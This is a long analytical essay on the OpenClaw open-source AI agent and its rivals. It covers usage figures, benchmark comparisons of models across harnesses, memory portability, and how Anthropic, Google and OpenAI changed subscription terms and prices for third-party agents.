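The Muse figures come closer to measuring use, but they have gaps. Apptopia's install figures are outside estimates, and they leave out people who message Muse in WhatsApp without downloading anything. They also don't distinguish someone who installs the app and never opens it again from someone who gives it access to their inbox. The 10 million figure seems to include everyone who has tried Muse even once. In the first week, 500,000 users sent 2 million prompts, an average of four each. That suggests people were trying Muse out more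 than relying on it, although a single request to an agent can start hours of work.

Reports that Muse outpaced ChatGPT compare it with the first days of ChatGPT's mobile app in 2023, when people had already been using ChatGPT on the web for half a year. Apptopia found that over 95 per cent of Muse's early users also used Facebook and 63 per cent used Instagram. Many Americans use both anyway, but Meta could reach these people in a way that no open-source project can.

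Even "active user" is hard to define for an agent. Suppose a parent has asked OpenClaw to watch for emails from school and send a Telegram message if homework is due. For ten days nothing arrives and the parent types nothing, but the agent keeps checking the inbox. Counting only people who sent a message would miss this parent, while counting every running agent would include those whose owners forgot to switch them off.

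### Whether interest in OpenClaw faded

By August, part of the technology press was writing about OpenClaw in the past tense. TechSpot thought its fame was declining because its idea had succeeded. It said rivals had adopted the idea, and most people had moved to agents "that do 80% of this" within an app they already paid for. The 80 per cent is a writer's guess, and TechSpot counts Claude Cowork among the products that adopted the idea, although Cowork's preview came out before the OpenClaw craze. TechSpot had also noticed other signs of decline. Forum users were sending newcomers to Hermes, the open-source agent from Nous Research, and there were lighter imitations such as zeroclaw. Through July, people complained that the Gateway failed to start after updates. When version 2.0 finally came out, the most popular comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, was from someone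 asking who still used OpenClaw.

Techzine asked whether the new version would make OpenClaw relevant again. The project had gone nearly seven weeks without a release, which looked like a bad sign because it had been releasing a version every couple of days.

Development continued during the pause. The release post, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, explains that the developers had set out to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, but had to rework almost everything else too. According to OpenClaw, 933 people contributed to the update, more than half of them for the first time, and it contains over 16,000 pull requests (changes that developers submit for approval). That is about half of all the pull requests the project had ever accepted, and over 300 for each day of the pause.

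Those numbers are strong evidence that developers had not lost interest, but weak evidence about everyone else. AI now makes writing code so easy that one enthusiast can submit dozens of changes, which Steinberger calls "prompt requests".

The main change for new users is in the setup. The installer looks for what the computer already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key or a local model, and TechSpot found that it checks that the chosen model can answer before saving the choice. The user can then leave most settings alone and finish setup by talking to the assistant. The browser app opens to a conversation, with earlier work in a sidebar. SiliconANGLE describes a search that finds an exact phrase in an old chat and reopens the messages around it.

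Version 2.0 also lets several people share one assistant. An owner can invite a colleague or relative into a live session and choose whether that person can only read, make suggestions or take part fully. The newcomer sees the context the assistant already has, so nobody has to explain the job again.

InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* found that the upgrade pleased some users but left others with broken Gateways, lost automations or models that would no longer accept their login. The update was meant to make OpenClaw easier for ordinary people, who defenders of integrated assistants say won't put up with this kind of maintenance.

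People who stayed with OpenClaw tend to use it for a few dull jobs, such as watching an inbox, comparing flights or tidying a media library. Some give it much more to do. Troy Hunt, who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their passwords have leaked, has written about how his small team uses OpenClaw. One bot helped him catalogue data breaches, and another searched the company's content for inconsistencies. In *Weekly Update 497*, Hunt wrote that he had spent $854 on Claude over a couple of weeks, which seemed a lot to him until he compared it with the cost of employing someone.

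This evidence doesn't establish whether the number of users fell. The two figures that might be comparable, 1.9 million downloads in March and 4.5 million new claws in July, suggest growth during months when attention was supposedly declining. But they may not measure the same thing, and the July figure predates version 2.0 and Muse. OpenClaw's share of the discussion has clearly fallen, because in January almost all of it was about OpenClaw.

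The pause in releases offers a way to check how many npm downloads were updates. Existing users had little reason to download the program again without a new version, so the totals for those weeks should be closer than usual to the number of new installations. If they fell to a small fraction of their earlier level, most of the earlier downloads were updates. The totals would still include downloads by automated tests, but the comparison would be more informative than another count of stars.

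OpenClaw has meanwhile become more like its rivals. In February Steinberger said it had succeeded because it ran on the user's own computer. After version 2.0 he told followers that his team had switched to a shared agent with cloud sessions, and that "local harnesses feel like relics of the past now". ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month* (2026), a summary of an InfoWorld article, reports that he asked in October why his work was still using his computer at all. He was talking about programming with large teams of agents, which needs more machinery than a family assistant does. OpenClaw users can also choose which cloud provider to rent from. Still, changes to both OpenClaw and Muse are narrowing the most visible difference between them, and the remaining differences are who controls the machine and who picks the model.

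### Figures that would show who is ahead

A useful count would be how many new users still give their assistant work in the twelfth week after signing up, when the novelty has worn off. This would also exclude forgotten installations. For Muse, usage in the weeks after Meta starts charging will be more informative than usage at launch.

The next thing to measure is how much people entrust to each assistant. Ten thousand users who let an agent pay bills and answer email are worth more to its owner than a million who ask it for recipes, and they will find it harder to leave. Connected accounts per person and completed tasks that involve money would each partly measure this. Meta must have both figures, since it already reports the average purchase size. The figures should also show how many people use more than one assistant, because neither company owns the assistant layer of someone who pays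 for dots at work and runs OpenClaw at home.

OpenClaw is hard to count this way because its users run it on machines all over the world, and many chose it to avoid being watched. Counting tokens at the model companies would avoid that problem, but a few heavy users would distort the total. The $10 million that Steinberger spent in one month would pay for more than 5,000 users like Hunt. A survey of ordinary households would be slower but fairer. It could ask people which assistant, if any, had done something for them in the past week, so that users of Muse, Siri and OpenClaw would all be counted the same way.

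The number of users matters less for judging whether OpenClaw restrains rival companies. Restraint would show up as changes in their prices or terms, but so far the changes anyone has traced to OpenClaw are in features. Meta copied the personality file, and Anthropic's agents now accept instructions over Telegram. If a rival let users choose another company's model or move their assistant's memory elsewhere, and cited OpenClaw as the reason, that would be better evidence of restraint than a high count of GitHub stars.

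## What is lost when the model or the assistant is changed

FitzGerald's case depends on being able to separate the model from the harness. An OpenClaw user can replace Claude with GPT by typing one command, but the new model may do the same job worse. Someone who leaves OpenClaw for another assistant has much more to move. In 2026 researchers often measured how well a model works in different harnesses, mostly on programming tasks, but there is much less evidence on what happens to an assistant's memory after a switch.

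### How OpenClaw changes the model

Every model company has its own format for requests and replies. OpenClaw has an adapter for each, which is code that translates between the company's format and its own. *AgentDecarbonizer* (Yan, Li and Liu, 2026) explains that this lets the rest of the program stay largely the same whichever model it calls. But an adapter only translates messages, and two models can behave very differently when given the same message.

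Tool calls often cause trouble because a model learns in training to write them in a particular way. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) compared open-weight programming models across four harnesses. One model, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, fixed 52.6 per cent of a set of software bugs in OpenHands, the harness it was trained in, but only 8.4 per cent in OpenCode, which could not read most of its tool calls. Stronger models make such mistakes too. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action, and ended 48 of Kimi's runs this way.

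Models also differ in how much text they can take in at once and how long a single reply can be. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in several harnesses. When a reply hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue. OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the limit failed. OpenClaw's workspace files can add 60,000 characters, or very roughly 15,000 tokens, to the model's instructions, which leaves a model with a small input limit less room for the task.

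Instructions that suit one model may not suit another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a program that automatically builds a harness for a given model to do software-security work. A harness built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 percentage points. It raised Gemma-4-31B's rate by 24.5 points, but a harness built for Gemma raised it by 32.2. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a better result: a harness tuned on GPT-5.4 improved the scores of models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google by 5 to 10 points. An OpenClaw user who has spent months refining AGENTS.md for Claude therefore can't know in advance whether the file will help or hinder GPT.

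Switching also has a small one-off cost. Model companies charge less for recently processed text that they have cached; OpenAI charges about a tenth of the normal price. Yan and colleagues found that input made up 99.1 per cent of the tokens in OpenClaw's work on 60 test tasks, and that caching covered 94.6 per cent of that input. The cache stays with the old company, so the first request to a new one is charged at full price for the whole conversation. Rotating between companies, as FitzGerald suggests, is therefore more expensive if the user switches in the middle of a job.

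### Models trained inside one harness

Experiments with small open-weight models show that training a model in one harness can improve its performance there substantially, but that much of the benefit disappears when the model moves to another harness. Thangarajah and colleagues tested Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, which fixed 49.7 per cent of bugs in its training harness and 20.4 per cent in the much simpler mini-swe-agent. The model it was built from fixed 25.2 and 14.0 per cent in the same two harnesses. The extra training widened the gap between them from 11 to 29 percentage points.

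*Orchard* (2026) found the same pattern. Its trained models solved 53.5 to 57.9 per cent of tasks in the harness used in their training and 19.0 to 28.0 per cent in another. In *CoTrace* (2026), researchers developed a model and a harness together. The model's success rate in mini-swe-agent fell from 34.7 to 24.7 per cent after training on worked examples. In the harness developed with it, the trained model solved 35.0 per cent of tasks.

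Most of these models have around 30 billion parameters and learned from examples from a single harness. They are a poor guide to Claude or GPT, because the companies that make those models sell them to customers who use many harnesses, and so have reason to train them on more than one.

### Leading models in and out of their makers' harnesses

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested the integrated companies' claim by running the same 80 programming tasks in different harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and in Deep Agents, LangChain's independent harness, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and in Deep Agents. The tasks came from private code or from contests held after training ended, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data. For both models, the average scores in the two harnesses were within about a point of each other. Claude's results differed by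 type of task, however. In Anthropic's harness, it scored 9 points lower on repairs to existing software and almost 24 points higher on contest puzzles, though Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results.

Li and colleagues ran five models in four independent harnesses on three sets of computer tasks, and also ran Claude and GPT in their makers' harnesses. *EvoX* (2026) compares Codex and Claude Code with a new independent harness, also called EvoX. Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code and two open-source harnesses.

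Two studies include OpenClaw. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests seven harnesses on 350 real software bugs, with three models and three runs of each combination. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a personal assistant's work, with 60 tasks such as scheduling a meeting by email, sorting PDFs, making a poster and resisting a malicious skill. A typical task takes about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls. Programs check the files and messages the agent leaves behind, and a language model judges anything fixed rules can't, such as the quality of a report.

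| Model | Tasks | Score in its maker's harness | Score in an independent harness | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60 assistant tasks | 56.8% (Codex) | 50.3% (OpenClaw) | Ding and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 350 bugs | 76.5% (DeepSeek Harness) | 79.8% (OpenClaw) | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80 programming tasks | 48.8% (Anthropic's agent kit) | 50.0% (Deep Agents) | Arjmandi |
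| GPT-5.5 | The same 80 | 55.6% (Codex) | 54.4% (Deep Agents) | Arjmandi |
| Claude Opus 5 | 120 general terminal tasks | 68.9% (Claude Code) | 65.4% (openJiuwen) | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 hard command-line tasks | 49.2% (Claude Code) | 57.1% (OpenHands) | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 120 general terminal tasks | 63.7% (Codex) | 66.4% (openJiuwen) | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 hard command-line tasks | 55.6% (Codex) | 60.3% (PI) | Li and colleagues |
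| GPT-6 Astra | Agent tasks | 80.2% (Codex) | 78.5% (EvoX) | *EvoX* |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 bugs | 95.1% (Claude Code) | 93.4% (OpenCode) | Liu and Han |

The maker's harness wins five of these ten comparisons and loses five. The four rows from Li and colleagues are slightly unfair to the makers, because each compares the maker's harness with whichever of four rivals scored highest. Even so, DeepSeek's own harness came last of the four with DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of the three sets of tasks. If training a model with its harness gave the strongest models a large and reliable advantage, the maker's harness would win far more often.

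The WildClawBench row is the best evidence for integration, and the results for the other models in that study strengthen it. GPT-5.4 gained 6.5 points by moving from OpenClaw to Codex, while three models from other companies lost 2.2 points on average from the same move. The 8.7-point difference is an estimate of how much better Codex suits OpenAI's model than it suits the others, separate from how good Codex is in general. With only 60 tasks, though, chance could account for much of the difference.

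Costs vary at least as much as scores. GPT-5.4 cost $0.33 a task in OpenClaw and $0.57 in Codex. On the hard command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 a task in PI, a deliberately minimal harness, and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also scored lower. Arjmandi found that, with GPT-5.5, Deep Agents cost about 1.2 times as much per solved task as Codex. With Claude, Deep Agents also appeared more expensive than Anthropic's harness, but missing billing records could reverse that result.

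### How much comes from the model and how much from the harness

OpenClaw's performance depends heavily on the model it uses. Ding and colleagues tested 19 models in it, and scores ranged from 19.3 per cent for Grok 4.20 Beta, at $0.16 a task, to 62.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, at $1.29. *RealClawBench* (2026), which takes its tasks from real OpenClaw sessions, also ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, with 65.8 per cent. A full run cost $46.54 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $1.35 with the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which scored more than 20 points below the leaders. That gap gives some idea of how much performance a user loses by choosing a cheap model small enough to run at home.

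Changing the harness can matter too. Ding and colleagues tried four of the models in four harnesses, and Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro scored 29.9 per cent in Claude Code and 48.1 per cent in Hermes. The model is estimated to account for nearly two thirds of the variation among the sixteen scores, the harness for just over a fifth, and the specific pairing of model and harness, together with chance, for the remaining seventh or so.

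*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) makes a more careful estimate from public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. Most models on the leaderboard appear in only one harness, so the model's effect can't be separated from the harness's. The paper therefore uses 35 runs in which models and harnesses overlapped. The model accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in ability, the harness for 14 per cent and the pairing for 5 per cent. These estimates are rough, and the harness's share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, another programming test, the shares were 88, 8 and 4 per cent.

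These percentages depend on which models a study includes. Mixing strong and weak models makes the choice of model look most important, but someone choosing between two good models may gain more from a better harness. In *DeltaScience* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems, moving the model HY4 to a different harness added 11.0 points, while changing the model within the same harness made a difference of 5.1 to 6.0 points.

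Some of the apparent effect of changing the harness is chance. When Liu and Han ran the same model in the same harness twice on 45 hard bugs, typically 13 per cent of the results switched between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13 per cent, while changing the model switched 26 per cent. They did find real harness effects, but only for particular pairs of model and harness. OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other harnesses with one model, but 14 points better than one of those harnesses with another model. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that Claude, GPT and Kimi kept the same ranking in Claude Code, in their makers' harnesses and in OpenCode.

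Small details of how the parts connect can matter more than which model or assistant is used. When Zheng and colleagues first tested OpenClaw, it had to submit each repair as text in a strict format, and it solved 19.3 per cent of the bugs. When they let it edit the files directly and collected the changes themselves, the same model in the same harness solved 71.2 per cent.

*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenClaw with Fo, the researchers' own company's assistant, on household errands. The errands took place in a simulated world of shops, clinics and landlords, with websites, inboxes and phone lines. Fo completed 71 per cent of them and OpenClaw 42 per cent. The test setup favoured Fo, because its makers designed the test and OpenClaw had fewer tools. For example, OpenClaw had no list for tracking unfinished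 errands.

Fo's success is awkward for the model companies, however, because its makers trained none of the three models it can run on, which come from Zhipu, Anthropic and OpenAI. With Fo's tools but only a one-sentence instruction, those models completed 50 to 64 per cent of tasks. Some of the benefit of integration therefore seems to come from designing the harness, tools and guardrails together, which a company can do with another company's model.

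### One user's move from Claude to GPT

Solomon Neas, who runs a complicated OpenClaw installation, moved its main work from Claude to GPT-5.4 in April 2026, after Anthropic changed its subscription terms. He describes the move in *Anthropic Broke My OpenClaw Stack. GPT 5.4 Put It Back Together*. This is one enthusiast's report, with no before-and-after measurements.

Neas divided the work among several models rather than just changing the model's name in the settings. He gave GPT-5.4 planning and coordination, sent long documents to Gemini, and kept Claude for reviewing designs in Anthropic's own software. OpenClaw handed large programming jobs to Codex or Claude Code. He wrote that he uses each model "in the environment where it actually behaves best", so even a committed OpenClaw user thought the model makers' own harnesses were better for some work.

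The written instructions took Neas a lot of work. He wanted the agent to search his own files before using paid outside services, but it didn't follow general advice to do so. It began to follow the rule only after he listed forbidden commands by name, gave examples of the reasons it gave for breaking the rule, and told it that he paid for wasted calls himself. He believes the remark about money helped, but he didn't test this separately.

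He also reorganised the assistant's memory. MEMORY.md became a short index to many small notes, each on one subject. The agent searches these notes by meaning instead of loading them all into the model's instructions. The search uses a small model on his own machine, so another company's price change can't break it. When Codex or Claude Code finds something worth keeping, it writes a short note on what happened, why it matters and where to file it, and OpenClaw adds this to the shared memory.

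It is hard to tell how much of this work the change of model caused. Before April, Neas had fixed a start-up script that crashed the Gateway at every message. OpenClaw itself caused other problems, such as trouble reading PDFs and an update that deleted some of his settings. But his files survived the move, as FitzGerald would expect, and the work went into getting different models to use them well.

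### What the memory files carry

When a user switches from Claude to GPT, the new model reads the same workspace files, but anything Claude learned and didn't save is missing from them. Claude may have worked out from many small corrections in a long conversation that its user dislikes morning appointments. If it never saved this, GPT has to work it out again from the old chats, if OpenClaw shows them to it at all. Models also interpret the same words differently. "Keep messages short" might mean one line to Claude and a paragraph to GPT, and the personality described in SOUL.md will probably change a little with each model. The tests of harnesses reveal little about these changes because they generally start each task without any history. Li and colleagues, for example, added no long-term memory to any harness.

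Assistants that keep their memory on a company's servers are harder to leave. ChatGPT has a list of saved memories, which the user can read and copy. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on past chats, but OpenAI introduced this without a list of what the system had concluded from them. Users can download their chats for another assistant to read, but not the habits that OpenAI's system has inferred, which is the part FitzGerald worried about.

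Claude shows users a written summary of what it remembers, which they can edit or copy. In March 2026 Anthropic added an import tool. The user pastes a prompt from Anthropic into their old assistant, asking it to list everything it knows about them, and then pastes the answer into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini the same month and also lets people upload their old chats. Gemini users can download their history through Google Takeout, the company's general export service.

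These tools make leaving a rival easier, which suits the company that provides them. They also rely on the old assistant to describe its user, and it may leave things out or make things up. Nanda got Muse to list and describe its memory files, so a user can presumably ask for a copy. The user could then move the notes, but the copy would not show whether Meta keeps anything else about them.

### Changing the harness

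OpenClaw makes it easy to switch models but not to switch to another assistant. Users might well want to switch assistants, since Zheng and colleagues found that Hermes beat OpenClaw by about two points with each of the three models they tested. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) also reports that Hermes completed more full tasks than OpenClaw with every model tested on both.

The text files are the easiest part to move. The new harness also needs the user's passwords, a new connection to each chat app, new permission from Google and the schedule of recurring jobs. A skill that calls one of OpenClaw's own tools may need rewriting. The old conversations are in OpenClaw's databases, which another program may not be able to read. Hermes has a command that imports settings, memories and skills from OpenClaw, which is possible because OpenClaw's format is public. A less popular harness may not have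 such a command, and its users may have to do the work by hand.

Changing the model can also change the harness, since Codex can take over the loop for OpenAI models. If the assistant then gets better or worse, the user can't tell whether GPT or Codex caused the difference.

### An experiment that would settle how much integration adds

Researchers could measure what is lost by running both Claude and GPT in each of three harnesses: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) sets the minimum at two models in two harnesses, with the task order, computer environment, scoring and stopping rules held constant. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also repeats every combination, which separates the effect of a good pairing from luck.

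The tasks should be errands like those Fo's makers used, but from a neutral author, and every harness should have the same tools. The experiment should measure how much more a model gains from its maker's harness than other companies' models do, as calculated above for GPT-5.4 in Codex. If Codex improves every model equally, it is just a good harness, and OpenClaw's volunteers could copy its methods. Only the extra gain for GPT depends on one company making both the model and the harness. Liu and Han calculated that a comparison of two harnesses needs about 445 tasks to detect a 5-point difference four times in five. This experiment would need roughly twice as many, because it compares one difference with another.

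A second part would test memory. Each model would spend three simulated months with the same household and write its own notes. The researchers would then swap the notes and give the models errands that depend on them, such as booking a dentist for someone who has often moved morning appointments but never said why. If GPT does as well with Claude's notes as with its own, the user loses little when the model is changed. Repeating the test with memories exported from ChatGPT and imported into Claude would measure what people lose when they change the whole assistant.

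Outsiders could run most of this today. Thangarajah and colleagues have written software that puts other companies' models behind Claude Code. Muse is harder to include. Olieslagers and colleagues compared Fo with OpenClaw partly because the commercial assistants most like Fo offered no way to run automated tests, let alone replace the model. Meta could run the test itself by putting Claude into Muse's harness. If the extra gain for a maker's own model were only a point or two, Zuckerberg's case would have to rest on easy setup, price and responsibility. If it were ten points, OpenClaw's users would complete fewer errands however good its harness became.

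## Whether model companies can price out an independent agent

People can run OpenClaw on Claude or GPT only while Anthropic or OpenAI will sell them the model at a price they can afford, and both companies also sell their own assistants. Foreclosure occurs when a supplier or platform uses its position to deny a rival something the rival needs, or to make it more expensive. Anthropic would be foreclosing OpenClaw if it blocked OpenClaw users from Claude, or overcharged them for it, to move them to its own apps. OpenClaw doesn't buy tokens itself, so higher prices would affect it through its users' bills.

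Whether a model company profits from blocking OpenClaw users depends on where those users go. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user spends $40 a month on the company's API to run OpenClaw, and the computing costs the company $10, leaving a profit of $30. The company's own assistant sells for $100 a month and earns it $60. If it blocks these users and some leave for a competitor, its profit rises only if more than half switch to its assistant. If the assistant earned only $12 a month, the company's profit would fall even if everyone switched.

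A model company has more reason to price out OpenClaw than one month's profit suggests, because people who move to the company's own assistant become less likely to leave the longer they use it. OpenClaw also puts pressure on every model company's prices by making models easy to swap, so a company might give up some sales to weaken it.

Anthropic has a good reason to sell to independent agents rather than price them out. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) estimate in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* that subscriptions bring in only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Much of the rest presumably comes from businesses that pay by use, and many of them build products on Claude. These businesses would notice if Anthropic started punishing customers who compete with it.

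### Anthropic's changing rules

In early 2026 many people ran OpenClaw on a Claude subscription instead of the API. They connected it through OAuth, a login method that gives a program a token in place of the user's password. Some left their agents working around the clock this way, according to *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜. Anthropic changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several programming tools suddenly stopped working with subscriptions.

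In mid-February, Anthropic revised its terms to match. travis.media's *How to Switch OpenClaw from Claude to ChatGPT* quotes the new terms as reserving subscription logins "exclusively for Claude Code and Claude.ai", and complains that nobody at Anthropic would confirm whether the restriction covered OpenClaw.

Anthropic emailed Claude Pro and Max subscribers with about a day's notice that, from 4 April, they could no longer use their plan's limits for "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X that the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Subscribers could keep using Claude in OpenClaw if they paid for "extra usage", which Anthropic charges by the token. Anthropic's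 *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* (2026) describes a one-time credit, equal to the subscription price, for existing subscribers who had switched on extra usage.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers and that some users' costs would rise as much as 50-fold. He worked for OpenAI by then, so he was criticising a competitor, and Anthropic had already forced him to rename the project. But users were angry too, and 字母榜 thought their reaction helped push Anthropic to reconsider.

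OpenClaw's developers soon documented another route. The command "claude -p" makes Claude Code take one instruction, print the result and exit. OpenClaw can use this command to run the copy of Claude Code already on the user's machine, and the login stays inside Anthropic's program. OpenClaw's *Anthropic (Claude)*, from mid-April, gives the command for switching an existing installation to this route.

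In May Anthropic announced separate monthly credits for this kind of automated use. VentureBeat listed them as $20 for Pro, $100 for the cheaper Max plan and $200 for the more expensive one. Anthropic presented this as restoring access, but heavy users would have been worse off, because the credits bought tokens at API prices and replaced a share of plan limits that could be worth far more. The change began on 15 June, and Anthropic paused it about two hours later. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that "claude -p" and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits.

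That did not cover every harness. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a programmer's blog post, described signing in to Claude from Pi, the harness whose loop OpenClaw once used. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would charge by the token, and the blogger reported that it did. Pi used the subscription login directly, whereas OpenClaw's newer route goes through Claude Code.

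In October Anthropic introduced a different credit, described in *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. Subscribers on the $100 plan get $100 a month, and those on the $200 plan, which Anthropic has since renamed Ultra, get $200. Pro subscribers get nothing. The credits expire each month, but subscribers can spend them on the ordinary API, and therefore on OpenClaw.

Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* currently bars outside developers from offering a Claude login in their own apps or sending requests through their users' subscriptions. A user may sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, which seems to allow OpenClaw's route. But the plan limits "assume ordinary, individual usage", which may not include an agent that works all night, and Anthropic may enforce its restrictions without notice. An API key is the safe choice, and the October credits make it much cheaper, but only for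 subscribers to Anthropic's own assistant.

### What Google and OpenAI allow

Google acted against OpenClaw users before Anthropic sent its April notice. Around 12 February, people who had connected OpenClaw through Antigravity, Google's programming tool, began losing access to Antigravity. Some were paying $250 a month for Google AI Ultra. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they received no warning and no obvious way to appeal, and that Steinberger said he would remove Antigravity support from OpenClaw.

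Google's reasons resembled Anthropic's. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* (2026) explains that OpenClaw had given users access to subsidised Gemini tokens and that the extra load had worsened the service. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user quoted a clause that forbids using Antigravity "in connection with products not provided by us". Google later promised clearer steps for restoring accounts but kept the ban, according to PiunikaWeb. The ban applied to the Antigravity login, so people could still pay for Gemini through its API.

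OpenAI did the opposite. On 2 May, Altman announced that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* (2026) put the cost at $23 a month, $20 for ChatGPT Plus and $3 for a service that hosts OpenClaw. OpenAI employs Steinberger and helps fund OpenClaw's foundation, but it hasn't limited this access to his project. Users of Zed's code editor can also sign in with ChatGPT.

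Before OpenAI launched dots in September, The Next Web thought the company was accepting higher computing costs to win subscribers. Dots compete with OpenClaw more directly than ChatGPT did. OpenAI has not withdrawn the permission, but it has become less generous. In June, the research firm SemiAnalysis ran OpenAI's and Anthropic's $200 plans to their limits. TechSpot (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan allowed up to $14,000 of use a month at API prices, against $8,000 for Anthropic's. OpenAI then halved the allowance on its $200 plan. By October, Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic's subscriptions offered over five times as much value as OpenAI's. A company can therefore make an outside agent much more expensive to run without closing the login.

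### What an agent costs at current prices

Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. At those prices, an agent that reads 50 million tokens and writes 1 million in a month would cost $500 for input and $50 for output, or $550 in total. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists lower prices for that newer model, and Anthropic's *Pricing* covers its cheaper models.

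The discount for cached text greatly changes these bills. In the last column, 94.6 per cent of input gets the discount, which is the caching rate Yan and colleagues measured in OpenClaw. The rest is charged at the price for storing new text for five minutes, a quarter above the normal input price.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Monthly bill without caching | Monthly bill with caching |
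|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $440 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $220 | $43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $110 | $26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 and $5 | $55 | $13 |

Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200. On Opus 5.5 with good caching, the example costs about twice as much as Pro and less than half as much as Max. That is much less than the average for a company's programmers in Claude Code, which Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* puts at $150 to $250 a month. The 50-fold increases in April could only have affected people who were using nearly all of a large allowance. Even SemiAnalysis's limit of $8,000 on a $200 plan is only 40 times the plan's price.

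An assistant that mostly waits may save little from caching, however. Suppose it checks an inbox every half hour and sends the model 20,000 tokens of instructions, memory and tool descriptions each time. That makes 1,440 checks and 28.8 million tokens in a 30-day month. OpenClaw's default cache lasts five minutes, so it expires before each check. On Opus 5.5 the user would pay $144 a month even if no email ever needed an answer. Users could reduce this with a longer interval or a cheaper model for the checks, but they would have to know to change the setting.

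### Why flat prices suit people better than agents

Companies price subscriptions on the assumption that most subscribers will use little of their allowance. SemiAnalysis estimates, according to TechSpot, that Anthropic breaks even on Pro and the $100 plan when subscribers use around 20 per cent of their allowance, and that OpenAI breaks even on its equivalent plans at 11.4 per cent.

People leave much of a subscription unused because they sleep, go to meetings or forget they have it, while an agent can use the whole allowance every week. Suppose Pro subscribers typically use a tenth of their allowance. If one in nine then connects an agent that uses all of it, average use reaches 20 per cent and Anthropic no longer makes a profit on the plan. It would have to raise the price for everyone, cut everyone's limits or charge agents separately. The companies' strongest defence is that they would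 face this choice even if they had no wish to harm OpenClaw.

Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40 per cent of the computing it uses to run models. At that level, its other customers would pay about six times as much as subscribers for the same amount of computing.

But the defence justifies a limit on use better than a rule about which software people use. Anthropic already limits how much most subscribers can use in five hours and in a week. A programmer who runs Claude Code up to the weekly limit costs Anthropic about as much as an OpenClaw user who reaches the same limit. Anthropic also sells some always-on work at a flat price, since Pro subscribers can schedule tasks in Claude's apps and verified Ultra subscribers have no five-hour limit.

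Anthropic could answer that OpenClaw users were much more likely to reach their limits, so checking which harness customers used was a quick way to identify the expensive ones. That is plausible, and Anthropic could support it by publishing average use for each harness. A badly designed harness could also waste computing power by breaking the cache, but the caching rate that Yan and colleagues measured makes this a weak complaint about OpenClaw, at least while it is working steadily.

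### Other ways to get a model

OpenClaw's users can switch to another model supplier. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* page points them to subscriptions from OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI, and warns that Anthropic can change its billing at any time. As long as one good supplier wants these customers, any other that turns them away mostly loses revenue. This protection would fail if all the strongest suppliers decided, even independently, that their own assistants mattered more than that revenue.

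Open-weight models are a firmer protection because their makers can't take them back. Any hosting company with the right hardware can run a copy, and competition between hosts keeps the price near the cost of computing. A maker could stop releasing new versions, but users could keep running the old one as it aged. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (2026) describes businesses already turning to Chinese and open-source models to make their budgets last.

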